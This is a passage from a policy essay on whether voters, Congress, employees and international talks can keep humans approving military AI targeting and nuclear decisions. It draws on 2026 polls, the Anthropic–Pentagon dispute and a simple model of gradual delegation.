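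The polls mostly favoured the company. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that 53 percent thought AI companies should be allowed to restrict how their technology is used, while 29 percent thought they should have to give the military full access. Among people who knew of the dispute, half called penalising the company government overreach and 35 percent called it necessary for national security. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a group that lobbies for AI regulation, commissioned a survey of 2,200 adults in early March and announced that three-quarters supported limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Both sponsors had a stake in the subject and used the same polling company, Morning Consult. An Economist poll by YouGov (2026) in the same week is more independent, and it also found more support than opposition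 for limits on the military's use of AI.

This did not deter Trump or Hegseth. In the ITIF poll, 56 percent had heard little or nothing about the dispute. Among Republicans who had heard of it, 44 percent thought the penalty was necessary and 39 percent thought it was overreach. Trump therefore risked little with his own voters, and most other voters were not paying attention.

Customers seem to have had more effect than voters. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban, and the reaction was so hostile that Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. A few days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would add wording against the deliberate surveillance of Americans and admitted it had rushed the announcement. The new wording did not cover targeting abroad.

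Anthropic sued, and on 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the ban, finding that the government had likely punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate version of the supply-chain label while it considered the case. In September, after the six-month phase-out period had ended, Mother Jones still described Maven as using Claude, so either the phase-out had not happened or the description was out of date.

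### Limits on targeting software

Both courts were asked whether the government could punish a supplier, not how the armed forces may use AI in war. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would have left Maven ranking targets in Iran as before. Congress also did little to limit the military's use of AI. Members wrote letters and held a hearing, but neither obliged the Pentagon to change anything.

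Guyer argues that the companies' terms of service did more than any law to define how the military used AI. Anthropic's terms best support this view, because the company gave up government business to keep them. However, they covered domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the targeting in Iran was neither. The Pentagon also had other suppliers, as Stanley's praise of Grok shows. Whether Anthropic's terms stopped anything depends on what the Pentagon would have done without them. The Pentagon said it did not want fully autonomous weapons, but it fought hard to avoid promising a supplier that it would not use them, perhaps on principle and perhaps to keep the option for later.

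According to Hegseth and Cooper, the limit on AI in Iran was that a person approved each target. Nobody has shown that leaders imposed this limit because they feared voters. Commanders had their own reasons to keep it, since a system that mistakes a school for a naval base can also mistake an ally for an enemy. The Pentagon had the rule before the war, and a defense secretary could relax it without asking Congress.

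## Could voters stop command decisions being handed to AI?

A later administration could abolish the rule that a person must approve every target, or keep the rule but give that person less and less time to decide. Either change would delegate command, which means handing software, in law or in practice, military decisions that officers or political leaders used to make. These decisions range from which truck a drone attacks to whether a country fires its nuclear weapons. People object to some kinds of delegation much more than others, so voters are unlikely to restrain all of them equally.

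### What people object to

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, asked people to rate how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from 1 to 7. Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States in January 2026, the month before the war with Iran began. In the three uses that did not involve killing, AI analysed satellite images to find supply routes, recommended evacuation routes, or controlled drones that disrupted enemy communications. In the other three, AI identified possible targets for air strikes, suggested attacks during combat, or ran a defence system that found and destroyed enemy units without human intervention.

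People in all nine countries found the autonomous system, which needed no human, the least acceptable use, but they did not reject it outright. Only the British average, 3.89, fell below 4, the middle of the scale. The system was a defensive one, and the researchers expect that a weapon built to attack would have met more principled opposition. The other two lethal uses, which people rated higher, closely resemble what Maven did in Iran.

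Of the attitudes Jungherr and colleagues measured, the belief that AI benefits society best predicted support for military AI. Each extra point on that belief went with 0.45 points more support, averaged over the six uses, compared with 0.17 for each extra point of hawkishness. The belief that machines must never make life-and-death decisions made almost no difference to the average. It went with lower support for the autonomous system, but the link between belief in AI's benefits and higher support for that system was about four times as strong. People who saw more danger in AI were slightly more favourable to its military use. Some of them may expect other countries to build the technology and think their own army cannot do without it, though a single survey cannot confirm that.

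General worry about AI is therefore a poor guide to what people think about weapons. In October 2026, AP-NORC asked Americans about AI in general, and about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep it under human control. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. A truck driver interviewed for the article mentioned *The Terminator*, a film about killer robots, but his main worry was losing his job.

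Polls that asked about lethal force found nearly as much agreement. The *MC AI Military Use Survey topline* (ARI, 2026) reports that in the March poll for Americans for Responsible Innovation, 53 percent definitely and 20 percent probably wanted a human operator to approve lethal force before an AI system could kill a target, and only 12 percent did not. ITIF's February poll, in which 79 percent favoured a human making the final decision, also found that 75 percent thought AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. Some of these people presumably object only to AI's mistakes and might change their minds if tests showed that it made fewer than officers do.

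Opposition also weakens when a rival has the weapon. In 2018 Ipsos found that 61 percent of people in 26 countries opposed lethal autonomous weapons. In the same year the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, found that 30 percent of Americans wanted their country to develop AI for warfare, rising to 45 percent if its adversaries were already doing so. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports a Gallup poll in which 48 percent of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent supported it. Gallup describes support as conditional on other nations developing them first. In the February poll for ITIF, 71 percent agreed that the United States should research and develop AI-controlled weapons to understand the technology and defend itself, even if it never used them. A government could therefore build the weapons with public approval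 and decide later whether to use them.

### The rules on human approval

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in an urgent case. The directive covers weapons, so it mostly does not apply to a tool like Maven, which only proposes targets.

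According to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive and adopt the most advanced AI models faster. Neither the order nor the rewriting needed a vote in Congress.

Governments have made firmer promises about nuclear weapons. The Biden administration's 2022 review of nuclear policy and its later planning guidance promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, describe similar promises by Britain and France in 2022 and an agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, China's president, in November 2024. They find little inclination anywhere to let software decide whether to use nuclear weapons. But these are statements of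 policy, and a later president could withdraw the American ones.

Members of Congress tried to put both kinds of limit into law after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Senators Kirsten Gillibrand and Elissa Slotkin each introduced a bill, and a bipartisan group in the House proposed another on human authority over autonomous weapons. In July the Senate Armed Services Committee approved text that would bar AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it left out Gillibrand's proposal to keep AI out of nuclear targeting too. Officers are more likely to use AI for targeting than for launch decisions, which no government says it wants to hand to AI. The text becomes law only if both houses pass it and the president signs it.

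International talks have produced less. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Before a review conference in Geneva that November, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed negotiating one. On 21 November the conference agreed only to spend two more years working on a possible agreement, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

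The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Government experts will recommend whether the result should be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome and noted that, in a UN General Assembly committee the month before, 163 states had called for negotiations (News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026)).

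Because one member can block a decision, support in 163 countries counts for little unless opinion changes in Washington and Moscow, and Russian voters cannot remove their government. Campaigners got round a similar obstacle in 1997 by negotiating the landmine treaty outside this forum. They could do so again, but a new treaty would probably lack the countries that make most of the weapons. Those countries have backed away from voluntary promises too. More than 60 governments, including the United States, signed a declaration on military AI at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that only 35 of 85 signed at the next summit, in Spain, and that the United States and China refused.

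### How politics could hold the line

Americans agree far more about requiring human approval for killing than they did about the war with Iran. Few voters in either party seem to want software to kill without that approval, so a politician who proposed allowing this would have little support. Defending human approval would carry little political risk, and the rule is easy to explain.

Congress can also act on this agreement. It funds the software and passes a defence act every year, to which members can attach conditions. In 1973 it stopped the bombing of Cambodia by cutting off the money, though only after years of war. The Democrats won both houses in November 2026, and some Republicans already support limits on military AI. A president could block such a condition only by vetoing the whole act.

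Polls might lead officials to hold back from delegating to AI even without a new law, since polls changed officials' advice in the experiments described earlier. The invented polls in those experiments were more one-sided than most real ones, but the 79 percent in ITIF's poll on human approval is close to the 81 percent that Smetana and colleagues invented for their Iranian crisis. None of the experiments concerned AI, but if officials treat it as they treated raids and nuclear strikes, a poll like ITIF's should make fewer of them recommend delegation.

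Employees can apply pressure that voters cannot, since only a few companies make the most capable models. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that led to the Maven system. Google did not renew the contract and promised not to design AI for weapons. When OpenAI replaced Anthropic at the Pentagon in 2026, the executive who led OpenAI's robotics team resigned in protest.

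The Google case also shows that such a victory may not last. Other companies, including Palantir, took over the work, and Maven was in use when the bombing of Iran began. Erskine and Miller note that Google dropped its promise about weapons in February 2025, and OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military uses a year earlier. Employees kept one supplier out for several years, but the Pentagon still got its targeting system. To do more, they would have to persuade several competing companies to refuse at the same time, or persuade Congress to bind them all.

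### What practitioners would forbid

Most of the people who would have to carry out any limits favour them. In a survey for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked 111 national security practitioners which red lines they would propose to prevent escalation or large-scale harm. The survey ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026. Eighty-seven percent of respondents worked or had worked for the U.S. government, typically for ten years.

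| Red line | Share who backed it |
|---|---|
| Humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| AI must not control nuclear command systems on its own | 89% |
| AI must not start military action that could escalate between states | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No autonomous escalation of operations | 65% |
| No lethal autonomy without human authorisation | 56% |
| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

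Agreement was strongest where governments had already promised restraint and much weaker over autonomous killing, which some armed forces are closer to adopting. The 56 percent is also well below the 73 and 79 percent of the general public who wanted human approval. The questions differed, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Still, practitioners seem to be stricter than voters about nuclear weapons but not about autonomous ones.

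Respondents to the IST survey most often feared that military AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders could control, and 62 percent put this among their top three concerns. But when asked about the main gaps in American defences against AI threats, 59 percent chose speed of response, more than chose anything else. A commander who shares both worries has a reason to shorten the time for human approval even though he thinks it dangerous.

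Sixty-one percent of respondents thought the United States should pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and 10 percent were opposed, though respondents rated international coordination the least effective of the safeguards they were asked about. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, supported the survey, and 93 percent of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. Officers who use targeting software every day might have answered differently.

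If people like these resist delegation, they will probably do so because they think it dangerous or wrong. That would be restraint by elites and would not show that voters had constrained anyone. Voters could still strengthen that restraint by giving officers or officials who have doubts a popular argument to use against their superiors.

### Why delegation could escape voters

Command can pass to software without anyone deciding that it should, whereas a president who orders a nuclear strike makes a single decision. Officers might first let a program sort images, then rank targets, then draft the legal case for each strike and finally flag its highest-confidence proposals for quick approval. Each change looks like a minor improvement. Most of them are also among the uses that people in the nine countries that Jungherr and colleagues studied found fairly acceptable, so the public may never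 see a proposal it would reject.

Rules tend to miss these early steps too. Erskine and Miller argue that international regulation has dealt mostly with weapons and other systems used in fighting, and has largely ignored software that advises leaders on whether to go to war. Such software looks harmless because it fires nothing. Leaders also use it in secret deliberations, and few governments want foreigners to regulate how they make up their minds. Erskine and Miller admit that its direct use in decisions to start a war is still largely speculative. But secrecy would keep voters as well as diplomats from scrutinizing it, and during the Iran war few Americans had heard much even about the AI that officials discussed openly.

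Keeping a human approver may satisfy voters without changing much. People tend to accept what a computer recommends, a habit called automation bias, and may do so more readily when tired or rushed. Jungherr and colleagues distinguish a formal human role from meaningful control, in which the person understands what the system is doing, can step in and can answer for the result. Most polls do not make that distinction. Most Americans told pollsters only that they wanted a human to make the final decision, and an officer who clicks "approve" every 30 seconds would meet that condition.

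A president, too, may keep sole authority to launch nuclear weapons while software selects the warnings he sees and estimates what the enemy will do next. Erskine and Miller expect leaders to rely on such advice more and more, and fear that some will treat it as the product of real judgment and so feel less responsible for the outcome.

Voters may even push leaders to delegate, because an unmanned aircraft that finds its own targets puts no pilot at risk. A president could present autonomous weapons as a way to bring crews home, and the popularity of drones suggests that many voters would agree. Their support would make it easier to delegate. The argument would be most persuasive in a long war with heavy casualties, when the pressure to delegate would be greatest.

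Finally, a leader can say that the enemy is doing it too. The polls suggest that this argument works on voters, and officials and companies already use it. The Pentagon wrote in its January 2026 AI strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI does not always do what its users intend. Erskine and Miller point out that technology companies gain commercially from describing a race with China, because it helps them resist regulation. The rivalry is still real, since China's army is also buying AI to identify and strike targets.

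The nuclear experiments suggest that officials, too, might listen to voters less if an enemy had already handed command decisions to AI. Polls had less effect on advice in Smetana and colleagues' North Korean crisis, where the enemy had already used nuclear weapons, than in their Iranian one. Applying this to AI is again an inference, and a weak one, because in that scenario North Korea had killed tens of thousands of people and could fire again, whereas an enemy that lets software choose its targets has not necessarily done anything worse than before. But if the inference holds, the enemy's example would weaken public opposition and make officials less attentive to what remained of it.

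### A nuclear order and a faster queue

The inequality from the first section shows why voters might stop a nuclear strike but not a gradual change in targeting. The voters' term is v × e × P, where v is the chance that the decision becomes known, e is the chance that people still care at an election, and P is the strength of their disapproval.

For the nuclear strike, v was 1, e was 0.5 and P was 8, so the voters' term was 4. This lowered the total from +3 to −1, and the president did not order the strike.

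Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an officer judges ten AI-proposed targets an hour, spending six minutes on each. The Pentagon wants to raise this to sixty an hour, or one minute each, in five equal steps. The whole change is worth 1.5 after subtracting strategic damage and the leader's scruples, and voters' disapproval of it is 4, half as strong as for the nuclear strike. Each step is therefore worth 0.3 and provokes disapproval of 0.8. The steps are internal orders, so v is only 0.1, and few people base their vote on such things, so e is 0.2.

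The voters' term for each step is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.016. The total for each step is +0.284, so the leader takes all five. He would refuse a step only if voters' disapproval of it reached a strength of 15, nearly twice that of their disapproval of the nuclear strike. If he had to announce the whole change at once and people cared about it as much as about a nuclear strike, with v = 1 and e = 0.5, the voters' term would be 2. The total would then be −0.5, and he would leave the rate at ten an hour.

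Voters would probably have less influence in a real case than in this one. Only a president can order a nuclear strike, but an unelected commander might set the rate of approvals, and he would have no reason to think about votes unless his superiors did.

Congress could raise v by requiring the Pentagon to publish how many targets each officer approves in an hour and how many proposals officers reject. Publication alone would not be enough, because even with v at 1, if e stayed at 0.2, the voters' term for one step would be 0.16, less than the 0.3 the step is worth to the leader. Voters would also have to care more, and a disaster such as the bombing of the school at Minab is most likely to make them care. If it raised e to 0.5, the term would be 0.4 and the leader would refuse the next step. But voters could connect such a disaster to hurried approvals only if the military had kept records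 of the approvals and had to release them.
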